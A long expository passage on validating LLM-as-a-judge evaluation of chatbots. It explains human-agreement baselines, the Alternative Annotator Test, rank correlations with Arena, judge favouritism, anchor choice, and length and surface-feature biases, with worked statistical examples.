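Selecting items on which people agree also exaggerates the judge's weakness. If the scores are unanimous, people's agreement is perfect, and any judge will fall short. But when He and colleagues used five raters to select commit messages with high agreement and tested the sixth, GPT-4 still scored significantly below that person. This is more serious than a mismatch on disputed items, because where people agree, there is less reason to think the judge's different score is equally defensible.

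They propose a score for cases that call for a single figure, which gives more weight to items on which people agree. A scorer that ignores the item and draws scores at their usual frequency gets 0, and a judge that is as close to the raters as they are to one another gets 1. If all five scores on a scale from 1 to 5 are equally common, an item rated 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one rated 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one rated 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. A judge that gives a 4 to both of the first two items scores 0.60. On the commit messages, GPT-4 scored 0.75 for what changed and 0.87 for why. A score above 1 would mean only that a judge was closer to the raters than they were to one another, not that it was more accurate.

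### The Alternative Annotator Test

A baseline still leaves the developer to decide how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a procedure that ends in a yes or no. Its steps are:

1. At least three people judge the same sample, usually of 50 to 100 items, and so does the LLM.
2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, the researcher calculates what share of the other people gave the same verdict as the LLM, and what share gave the same verdict as the person set aside.
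3. The LLM earns a point on each item where its share is at least as high as the person's. The person earns a point where theirs is at least as high as the LLM's. If the shares are equal, both earn a point. Dividing the points by the number of items gives two advantage probabilities, ρ_LLM and ρ_person.
4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_LLM is greater than ρ_person − ε. The tolerance, ε, is an allowance for the cost of human labels.
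5. The researcher repeats this for every person and corrects for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Expert labels cost more, so a developer may accept a larger loss to avoid paying for them.

Suppose that, over 100 items, the LLM does better than the person on 10, the person does better on 18 and they tie on 72. Then ρ_LLM is 0.82 and ρ_person is 0.90. The LLM's shortfall of 0.08 is significantly smaller than the ε of 0.2 used for experts, so it wins against an expert. With an ε of 0.1, it would not win. A pass can therefore mean that the LLM is slightly worse but much cheaper, and a reader needs to know ε to interpret it. Across the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried, nearly every model passed when ε was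 above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05.

Passing the test supports using the LLM in place of one more rater of the same kind, for the same task and criterion, within the chosen tolerance. It does not show that the LLM can replace the whole panel, or that the panel was right. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for verdicts such as "A", "B" or "tie", a judge that always gives the majority's verdict has an advantage probability of 1, the highest possible. It would get this score even if the majority were wrong on every item.

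The test can be too easy when people give most items the same score. In one set of news summaries, people gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time, so a judge that gave every summary the top score would pass. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the rarer scores in such cases, and testing each criterion separately.

They also ran the test on MT-Bench votes from three experts. All six models failed, even with the lenient ε of 0.2. GPT-4o had matched the experts' majority 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, ties included, which would usually be read as human-level performance. The failures are weak evidence that the models were worse than people, because each expert had judged only about 82 of the pairs and most pairs had just two votes. But they do mean that these votes were not enough to justify replacing people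 with a model. MT-Bench was the only one of the ten datasets on which no model passed with any of the prompts they tried.

Those models date from 2024. *AltRA-Test* (2026) adapts the procedure for studies in which different people judged different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human verdicts for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel is about as high as within the all-human one. LLMs passed in about half of the cases, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

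### A high score among raters who disagree

Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues (2026), in *STATe-of-Thoughts*, used the Alternative Annotator Test to check GPT-5-mini as a judge of persuasive writing. They recruited 288 people online and showed each of them 10 of 50 pairs of LLM-written arguments for banning single-use plastics. Participants had to choose one argument from each pair. GPT-5-mini had an advantage probability of 0.841 and matched the majority on 72.0% of the pairs. The participants agreed with one another only 56.0% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and their alpha was 0.118.

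Bamberger and colleagues conclude that the judge is well aligned with human judgement on this topic. The 0.841 sounds like a wide lead over people, but an ordinary participant would also have scored well. Two participants make the same choice 56% of the time, and each time the newcomer earns a point for drawing level. In the other 44% of cases, the newcomer is as likely as the other person to be on the majority's side, which adds 22%. Another participant would therefore score

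0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.78

So the judge's lead over a person is about 0.06. The same calculation puts another MT-Bench expert at 0.83 or higher, above GPT-4o's 0.77.

Comparing the 72.0% directly with the 56.0% would repeat the pooling mistake, because the first figure is agreement with a majority and the second is agreement between individuals. If participants split in the same proportion on every pair, 56% agreement would imply a split of about 67 to 33, and a single participant would match the majority about 67% of the time. If the split varied between pairs, that 67% would be lower. The judge may well predict the majority better than one participant does, but with only 50 pairs, its 72% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

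Calderon and colleagues advise caution when raters agree this little. They recommend using more items and a tolerance of at most 0.1. They also ask researchers to report agreement among the raters, as Bamberger and colleagues did. Agreement can be low even when participants are careful, because people differ in what persuades them, but low agreement still limits what the judge can replace. A judge that predicts the more popular argument in 72% of pairs may be useful for sorting thousands of arguments but still predict a particular reader's response poorly.

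### Less noise or the same mistakes

A judge can be better than one person. People get tired, misread and click the wrong button, and a judge that makes fewer such errors would estimate the majority view better than a single rater does. Suppose again that people are right 85% of the time, while the judge is right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent of theirs. The judge would agree with one person in 81.5% of cases, while two people would agree with each other in 74.5%. It would agree with the majority of three people in about 90% of cases, while another person would do so in 81%. Here the judge beats even the matched baseline because it is more accurate than a single rater.

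On this reading, the MT-Bench figures favour GPT-4. If all mistakes were independent, the 81% agreement between labellers would imply that each was right about 89% of the time, and GPT-4's 85% agreement with them would imply that it was right about 94% of the time. The votes that Zheng and colleagues cast themselves provide some further support. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with 92% of their 201 first-turn votes and 88% of their 205 second-turn votes, compared with 85% of the other labellers' votes. Zheng and colleagues may have been more careful than the people they recruited, but they had also written the questions and the judge's instructions, so they may simply have shared GPT-4's criteria.

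The calculation fails if people and the judge make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 80% of pairs both a person and the judge are right 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the worse answer is more appealing, perhaps because it sounds confident. People choose the better answer in only 30% of these pairs, and the judge never does. The results are:

| | One person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 78% | 72% |
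| Agrees with another person | 77% | 80% |
| Agrees with the majority of a large panel | 86% | 92% |

The judge is less accurate than a person but agrees better with people, both individually and as a group. Adding raters does not help, because a larger panel is more likely to choose the wrong answer in the misleading pairs. Holding out a rater doesn't help either, because that rater makes the shared mistake less consistently than the judge does. LLM judges could plausibly share people's mistakes, because developers have often trained the underlying models on human preferences.

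This matters less if the developer only wants to know which answer most people prefer, because the majority's choice is then correct by definition and the judge only has to predict it reliably. If the developer wants to know which answer is accurate, agreement cannot distinguish a less noisy judge from one that shares people's mistakes. Researchers then need a standard that does not depend on the raters' votes, such as the correct solution to a mathematics question. In a small test on ten such questions, with the answers shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 judgements, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

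## Agreement on single answers and agreement on rankings of chatbots

Most of the agreement rates and kappas above measure agreement on single answers or single pairs of answers, which researchers call item-level agreement. A developer deciding which version of a chatbot to release usually wants to know about system-level agreement, which is whether the metric's scores, averaged over many prompts, put whole chatbots in the same order as people do. A metric can agree well with people at either level and poorly at the other.

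### Three correlation coefficients

At both levels, researchers often report a correlation, which ranges from −1 if the metric's scores and people's scores are exact opposites, through 0 if they are unrelated, to 1 if they match perfectly. There are three common versions.

Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's ρ ignores the size of the scores and compares only the ranks. If there are n chatbots without ties, and d is the difference between a chatbot's rank according to people and its rank according to the metric, then

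ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ compares the chatbots two at a time. If the metric and the people put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's τ is the easiest rank correlation to interpret, because (1 + τ)/2 is the share of chatbot pairs that are in the same order in both rankings. A τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the same order, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

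The coefficients can differ greatly when one chatbot is much worse than the rest. Suppose people give four chatbots average scores of 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 and a fifth chatbot 2.0. A metric also gives the fifth 2.0 but reverses the order of the other four scores. Pearson's r is 0.995, Spearman's ρ is 0 and Kendall's τ is −0.2. Pearson's r is almost perfect only because the metric and the people both score the fifth chatbot far below the others. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found that outliers like this one often made researchers too confident in metrics for machine translation.

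### Word overlap and single replies

The study that turned many researchers against word-overlap metrics for chatbots tested them on individual replies. Liu and colleagues took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus, a collection of technical help chats. For each conversation they gathered five replies, ranging from nonsense to good. One was a random line from elsewhere in the data, three came from dialogue systems, and a person wrote the fifth.

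Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how appropriate each reply was, from 1 to 5. The researchers dropped two volunteers who agreed poorly with the others. The median kappa between raters was about 0.55.

They then compared the ratings with two kinds of metric. BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE measure word overlap with a reference reply. Embedding metrics represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses have similar numbers, and measure how close the two replies are. Such a metric can give credit for a synonym. The Spearman correlations over 100 replies from each source were:

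| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 (single words and pairs) | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 (runs of up to four words) | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, average of all words | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| Embeddings, best match for each word | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Embeddings, most extreme values | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Half of the raters with the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

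BLEU and the embedding metrics correlated weakly and positively with human ratings on Twitter, but no metric had a statistically significant correlation on Ubuntu. With 100 replies, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be significant, so the Ubuntu result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one. The correlation between raters was calculated for two pooled groups, and individual raters would have matched each other less closely.

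BLEU-4 shows why the choice of correlation coefficient matters. Only four replies scored above a billionth, because a chatbot's reply rarely shares four words in a row with the reference. The program adds a tiny amount for shorter matches, which keeps the replies in roughly the order BLEU-2 gives them. BLEU-4's Spearman correlation on Twitter was therefore almost as high as BLEU-2's, but its Pearson correlation was only 0.14, compared with 0.39 for BLEU-2.

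The embedding metrics nevertheless separated the systems clearly. On Ubuntu, a neural network that picks replies from a database averaged 0.650, while two simpler word-matching systems averaged 0.571 and 0.536, all with margins of error of only 0.003. Such narrow margins mean only that the metric would give nearly the same averages again, but without the human ratings, a researcher might have concluded that it detects quality. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use a metric on a new task until they have compared it with human judgements on that task.

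These results don't establish how well the metrics rank chatbots, because a weak correlation on single replies can come from random errors, which averaging over many replies reduces.

### What averaging can and cannot remove

Suppose people prefer chatbot A's answer to B's on 60% of prompts. A metric agrees with them on only 60% of prompts, barely better than a coin toss, and its errors are equally likely in either direction. It chooses A in 60% of the cases where people do and in 40% of the cases where they choose B. A's win rate according to the metric is

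0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%

This is much closer to an even split than the true 60%, but A is still ahead. With 100 prompts, the metric would rank A first only about two times in three. With 1,000 prompts it would do so about 90% of the time, and with 10,000 almost always. Given enough prompts, any metric that agrees with people more than half the time will get the order right, as long as its errors don't favour either chatbot.

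Now suppose a metric agrees with people on 90% of prompts, but its errors all favour B. People prefer A on 54 of 100 prompts and B on 46. The metric gives ten of A's wins to B, so B wins by 56 to 44. Five such errors would have been enough to make B the winner. Testing more prompts would make the wrong result look more certain, because errors that all favour B don't cancel out.

von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, call this favouritism and propose a way to measure it. They take A's lead over B according to the metric, subtract A's lead according to people and divide by the number of errors. In the example, A's lead changes from 8 to −12 through ten errors, so the score is −20/10, or −2, the most extreme value in B's favour. If the errors favoured A and B equally, the score would be 0, however many there were. A correlation or agreement rate cannot make this distinction,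 because it counts errors without regard to which chatbot benefits. The score treats people's votes as correct, so it measures favouritism relative to the voters.

*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (2024) makes the same point about machine translation. It compares a metric to a measuring stick and argues that the stick's length should not depend on the object it measures.

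### Five judges and nine chatbots

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured agreement on single answers and on chatbot rankings using the same data. They took 4,000 Arena votes from 2025 on pairs of answers from nine chatbots, leaving out votes for a tie or "both are bad". Five LLM judges compared the same pairs in both orders.

| Judge | Kappa with votes | Spearman with people's ranking | Kendall with people's ranking |
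|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 0.30 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

All the kappas are low, partly because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie a judge called counted as a mismatch. Each pair of answers also had only one vote, which may have been careless or unusual. Even so, Haiku and Flash-Lite put 34 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the same order as people did, because averaging removed most of their disagreement with single voters.

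Opus and Sonnet had kappas only slightly below Haiku's, but each put six of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the wrong order, and Luna misordered 15. Luna ran with reasoning switched off, and Han and Kim could not tell whether its errors came from the model or from this setting.

With only nine chatbots, random errors could have produced any of these rankings, so Han and Kim looked for favouritism directly. They counted a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. They then compared each judge's average score for each company's chatbots with the voters' average. Opus scored Anthropic's chatbots 0.10 higher than voters did and Alibaba's 0.19 lower. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine chatbots, while Opus and Sonnet ranked it fourth.

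Haiku and Flash-Lite also scored Anthropic's chatbots differently from the voters, by 0.10 and 0.11 lower. This did little harm to the two judges' rankings, because voters had already put Anthropic's three chatbots in the last three places. Some of the difference may not be favouritism, since a judge that agrees with the majority more consistently than a single voter does will also produce more lopsided scores. Greater consistency cannot explain Opus's higher scores for Anthropic, because they went against the voters' ranking.

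If Haiku is biased against Anthropic's chatbots, the ranking will stay accurate only while people also rank those chatbots last. A high correlation on one set of chatbots therefore doesn't guarantee a high correlation on another.

Han and Kim also tested whether more verdicts would help. They took 23 pairs of chatbots in which voters gave one side a win rate of at least 60%, counting ties as half, and repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite each reliably identified the voters' favourite in 22 of the pairs, while samples of 25 human votes did so in only 15. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively at every sample size. A few dozen verdicts per pair may therefore be enough if the judge's preferences match the voters' well, but collecting more verdicts can't make up for a poor match.

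### Correlation with Arena's ranking

Many developers use a fixed set of prompts and an LLM judge to predict where a chatbot would rank on Arena. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested how well this works for 18 chatbots. They used 12 LLMs as judges and two popular sets of prompts: AlpacaEval, which has a later version that adjusts for answer length, and Arena-Hard, a selection of demanding prompts from Arena's users.

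Strong judges easily reached correlations above 0.90 with Arena's ranking. When the judges compared pairs of answers to the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo both reached a Spearman correlation of 0.94, and Llama-3.1-70B, an open model, reached 0.93. Weak judges did much worse. Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.28 on Arena-Hard and −0.13 on AlpacaEval.

Agreement with human rankings also depends on how a judge's scores are combined. Llama-3.1-70B gave many answers to the AlpacaEval prompts nearly the same score, and averaging these scores produced a Spearman correlation of only 0.56 with Arena. Using the same scores to pick a winner on each prompt and then applying the Bradley–Terry model raised the correlation to 0.88, because the wins preserved small differences that the averages had hidden. The correlation therefore describes the judge, the prompts and the method of combining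 verdicts together.

Even a very high correlation can hide errors among the best chatbots. Suppose a metric reverses the top three of ten chatbots and orders the other seven correctly. The first and third are each two places off and the second is in the right place, so

ρ = 1 − 6 × (2² + 0² + 2²) / (10 × 99) = 0.95

The metric is wrong about every comparison among the three leaders, and a developer who trusted it would choose the third-best chatbot. Kendall's τ for the same ranking is 0.87, since 42 of the 45 pairs are in the right order. Both coefficients give each of the seven weaker chatbots as much weight as each leader, although the developer may have no interest in the weaker ones.

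Gao and colleagues recalculated Kendall's τ using only pairs of chatbots with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs too close to rank from people's votes. Nearly every setup did much worse on these close comparisons. For GPT-4o with the AlpacaEval prompts, τ fell by about 0.25 when the chatbots were within roughly 40 rating points of each other, a gap at which the stronger chatbot wins about 56% of votes.

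How often a judge agreed with people on single answers was also a poor guide to how well it ranked chatbots. Gao and colleagues ordered the twelve judges by how often they picked the answer people preferred, and again by how well their rankings of chatbots matched people's. The two orders differed considerably, even when both used the same prompts and answers. One-sided errors may explain this, since they can spoil a ranking without lowering the agreement rate much. Whatever the cause, a developer who wants to rank chatbots should choose a judge by how well its rankings match people's.

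High correlations with Arena don't carry over to every task. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a study of marketing ideas, found that Spearman correlations between LLM judges' rankings and those of human panels were typically 0.35 or lower. Changing the judge often changed the order of the models. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges put three different models first on MT-Bench, but four of the five produced the same order on MindEval. Testing several judges shows whether the ranking depends on the judge, though judges that agree may still share a bias.

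### Comparing every chatbot with an anchor

Comparing every pair among 22 chatbots takes 231 comparisons per prompt. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard instead choose one chatbot as an anchor and compare each of the others only with it, which takes 21. This method assumes that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A would beat B. LLM judges sometimes break this rule on single prompts, so the method relies on the rule holding on average.

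In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 chatbots as the anchor, using 750 prompts from a newer version of Arena-Hard. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the resulting rankings had an average Kendall correlation of 0.48 with Arena's ranking. The correlation ranged from 0.32 with OpenAI's o3 as the anchor to 0.58 with Qwen3 32B.

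The strongest model in the set, o3, was the worst anchor. It beat all the other chatbots on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't be used to tell which of the others is better. A very weak anchor also does little to separate the chatbots, because nearly all of them beat it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that two chatbots had different results against the same anchor in 45% of cases with o3 and 61% with o3 Mini, a model nearer the middle.

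The lost information makes close comparisons difficult. If one chatbot does better than another in 55% of the cases where their results differ, a developer needs about 617 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the anchor, that requires about 1,370 prompts, nearly twice as many as the benchmark has. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing chatbots directly when there are only two or three, and using a middling anchor for long rankings. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the worst anchors.

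The average of 0.48 is not directly comparable with the 0.94 from Gao and colleagues, because the first is a Kendall correlation and the second is a Spearman correlation. Kendall's is usually lower for the same pair of rankings. Gao and colleagues also reported Kendall's τ, which was 0.80 and 0.84 for the same setups with GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo. These judges put 90% to 92% of chatbot pairs in the same order as Arena, compared with 74% for DeepSeek-V3 with an average anchor. The gap is still large, though smaller than the difference between 0.48 and 0.94 suggests.

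The choice of chatbots is a more likely cause of the low correlations with Arena than the anchors are. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had five judges compare all the pairs directly, the correlations were still only 0.33 to 0.51. All 22 chatbots were recent models, and Gao and colleagues had already found that rankings become much less accurate when chatbots are close in quality. But the judges and prompts also differed between the two studies, so this explanation remains uncertain. Arena's own ranking is also an imperfect standard, partly because developers have had unequal access to the site.

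### Inversions, omissions and insertions

A single correlation doesn't tell a developer what kind of mistake to expect. Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023), in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*, instead take each pair of chatbots and ask whether people and the metric find a statistically significant winner. The metric can be wrong in three ways:

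- In an inversion, people clearly prefer A and the metric clearly prefers B.
- In an omission, people clearly prefer one chatbot but the metric finds no clear difference.
- In an insertion, people show no clear preference but the metric finds a clear winner.

After an inversion, a developer may release the worse version. After an omission, they may discard an improvement, and after an insertion, they may spend time and money on a change that users wouldn't notice. Mathur and colleagues earlier proposed counting false and missed differences between machine translation systems.

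Deriu and colleagues tested five metrics that predate LLM judges. They used replies from five chatbots and a person, which gave 15 pairs. Crowd workers compared each pair in 50 conversations, with three workers judging each comparison, and the metrics scored replies in 1,000 conversations. Converted from percentages to numbers of pairs, the results were:

| Metric | Correct | Inversions | Omissions | Insertions |
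|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEB | 9 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| GRADE | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| USL-H | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| MAUDE | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| HolisticEval | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

On average, the metrics were correct on 47% of pairs. They reversed people's preference on 10%, missed a difference that people had found on 10%, and showed a difference that people had not found on 33%. GRADE and USL-H were correct on the same number of pairs, but USL-H more often showed a difference that people had not found. USL-H would suit a developer who wants to catch every possible improvement and then check the candidates with people. DEB never reversed people's preference, but 15 pairs are too few to show that it would rarely do so.

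An insertion may reflect a real difference that the small human sample missed, or a slight bias in the metric that became statistically significant because the metric's sample was large. If chatbot A wins 55% of comparisons, for example, 50 judgements are too few to establish that it is better, but 1,000 are enough. Only more human judgements can distinguish a real difference from bias. When Deriu and colleagues used the human judgements to correct the metrics statistically, no inversions remained.

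Han and Kim's results can be sorted in a similar way for current judges. Voters had a statistically significant favourite in 23 pairs of chatbots:

| Judge | Same winner | Inversions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 |

Opus and Sonnet look better here than their Kendall correlations of 0.67 suggest. They missed several differences, but the clear winners they found were usually the voters' choice, whereas Luna's were wrong half the time.

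A developer without human votes could try to catch such a judge by comparing its results with a second judge's. This partly worked for Luna, which agreed with Haiku on a clear winner in only eight of the 23 pairs. Seven of those eight matched the voters' choice. But Haiku and Flash-Lite, the two best judges, made their one inversion on the same pair, so comparing them would not have revealed it.

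## Whether the metric responds to quality or to surface features

A metric can agree with people about single answers and about rankings without responding to anything they care about. If people always choose the better answer, and the better answer is also the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs, a program that picks the answer with more words will agree with them 80% of the time, even though it ignores what the words are.

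The construct is the quality that developers want a metric to measure, such as helpfulness or accuracy. A metric has construct validity if its results depend on that quality and not on something else that accompanies it in the sample. Length and formatting are surface features, because a writer can change them without making an answer more helpful or accurate. A metric that only counts words has no construct validity for helpfulness, and its agreement with people would fall sharply once chatbots began to pad their answers.

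The word counter also gives the same score every time, so repeatability is not evidence of validity either. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers from a very small language model on a scale from 0 to 100, and two small LLM judges each scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.28 and 0.34, respectively. Disagreement among the human raters cannot explain the low correlations, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.97.

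### Testing a judge with small edits

Researchers can test what a judge responds to by changing one thing in a text and seeing whether the verdict changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Invariance means that the verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the construct unchanged, and sensitivity means that it should change when an edit changes the construct, even if the edit is small.

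A judge needs both invariance and sensitivity, because it could be perfectly invariant by giving every text the same verdict, or perfectly sensitive by changing its verdict after any edit. Most research on bias in LLM judges tests only invariance, for instance by swapping the order of the answers.

This study aimed to measure whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. For example, if the claim is that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit can extend it to all basins, or strengthen it by deleting "may" or adding "substantially". Reordering the clauses or changing the formatting should make no difference.

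A language model wrote the edits, and people judged which ones changed the claim. Three annotators labelled all 478 sentence pairs without knowing which sentence had been edited, and any two of them agreed on 85% of labels on average. Chen and colleagues kept an edit only if most annotators read it as intended, which left 246 edits that made a claim go further and 96 that did not.

Seven LLM judges then graded the claims, which came from four domains. Judges differ in how readily they change a grade, so the researchers set each judge's threshold so that it kept its verdict after at least 90% of the harmless edits. With these thresholds, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits on average, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that made a claim go further.

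| Judge | Verdict kept after a harmless edit | Verdict changed after a wider scope | Verdict changed after a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 62.9% | 50.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 90.6% | 47.4% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.8% | 47.4% | 34.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 95.8% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.6% | 36.2% | 14.0% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 97.9% | 23.9% | 10.7% |
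| Llama 4 Scout | 97.9% | 9.5% | 9.2% |

Llama 4 Scout would have tied for first in a study that used only harmless edits, but it missed about nine in ten of the edits that mattered. All seven judges detected edits that widened the scope more often than edits that strengthened a claim. They did worst when a hedge such as "may" was removed, changing their verdict only 21% of the time.

These figures may understate what the judges can do. A judge may detect that a claim has become stronger but still give it the same grade because the scale is too coarse. All seven are also small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones may be more sensitive.

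The 31.9% result applies most directly to chatbots that summarise research or give medical advice, where a missing "may" can mislead the reader. It does not estimate how often a judge would miss a difference between two chat answers, because answers from two chatbots usually differ by much more than a word or two and people evaluate them on many qualities besides caution. For chat in general, it shows that a judge can pass every test of invariance and still need a separate test of sensitivity.

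A judge may change its verdict for the wrong reason. It can easily flag the right document on the wrong grounds, so *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) scores the reason a judge gives when it flags a problem.

The study of overclaiming also leaves out length, the surface feature that has caused the most trouble in chatbot evaluation. Chen and colleagues had planned two kinds of harmless edit that lengthened sentences, but they dropped both because the annotators could not agree on whether the extra words changed the claim.

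### How well surface features predict the labels

Chen and colleagues also examined five public sets of labels that researchers use to validate judges. They trained simple predictors on surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting, the number of hedging words and short runs of characters. Four of the sets contain pairs of answers, so for those the predictor had to guess which answer the label favoured, and random guessing would be right half the time.

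| Set | Labels predicted from surface form |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |

The fifth set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers, which the predictors guessed only slightly better than chance.

On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agrees with the labellers 85% of the time, but a predictor that cannot follow the content already reaches 67%. Two labellers agree with each other 81% of the time when neither calls a tie. That leaves only about 14 percentage points to distinguish a judge that follows the content as well as a person does from one that cannot follow it. The gap is approximate because the figures come from different selections of votes.

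We cannot conclude that the labellers voted for length or formatting. The six chatbots on MT-Bench differed greatly in quality and probably in style. If GPT-4's answers had a recognisable look and were usually better, a predictor could use that look to guess the votes of a careful rater who ignored style. Chen and colleagues think the labellers may also have preferred longer answers simply because they were longer, but cannot tell from their data. To find out, researchers would have to show people the same content at different lengths and in different formats.

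RM-Bench has the lowest figure because its makers wrote every answer in three styles, so style does little to predict which answer is right. RewardBench's makers tried a simpler remedy, limiting the length of the preferred answers so that a judge could not succeed by choosing the longer one. This failed because the preferred answer is now the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge can score above chance by choosing the shorter answer.

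### From a repeated list to a length correction

In an early test of whether model judges favor longer answers, Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded items before the originals, so a five-item list became a ten-item one. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers, and GPT-4 failed on two. All three judges correctly called a tie when the two answers were identical.

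GPT-4's judgments of chatbots can depend heavily on how much the chatbots write. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each chatbot's answers to 805 prompts with its own. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that telling chatbots how much to write changed their scores. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

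Their remedy is a regression that estimates how much of a chatbot's win rate comes from length:

P(chatbot wins) = logistic(q + φ × tanh(d/s) + p)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The terms are:

- q, the chatbot's general advantage over GPT-4 Turbo, whatever the length of its answers
- d, the difference in length between the two answers, and s, the standard deviation of those differences
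- φ, how strongly the judge's verdicts on this chatbot depend on length
- p, an adjustment for the prompt, since GPT-4 Turbo is easier to beat on some prompts than on others.

The tanh function flattens for large differences, so each extra paragraph counts for less than the one before. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, the researchers set the length difference d to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the chatbot would have won if its answers had been as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

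Suppose q is −0.4, φ is 1, p is zero, and the chatbot's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The regression gives the chatbot a 59% chance of winning, since logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) = 0.59. If the length difference d is set to zero, the chance falls to logistic(−0.4), or 40%, so the chatbot was ahead only because its answer was longer.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 chatbots, it raised the Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07). *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later reported correlations of 0.92 to 0.94 between AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena. That study used other chatbots and perhaps uncorrected scores, so it doesn't refute the 0.98 correlation, but 0.98 may not hold for every set of chatbots.

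### When a longer answer is a better one

The regression cannot show why longer answers win. If they win because they include a step or a warning that shorter ones omit, φ will include that benefit as length bias and the correction will remove it. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that comparing answers as if they had the same length is a simplifying assumption. Even after the correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored about ten points lower with concise answers than with detailed ones. The gap may be leftover bias, or the concise answers may have lacked something useful.

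Correcting for length slightly raised the correlation with Arena, which is some evidence that the correction removed more bias than credit for useful detail. If the judge had rewarded length only where voters valued the extra detail, the correction should have lowered the correlation. The increase suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's scores favoured long answers more than voters did. The comparison cannot show how much length ought to count, because voters may favour long answers too. The correction may also penalise necessary detail on particular tasks, even though the overall correlation improved.

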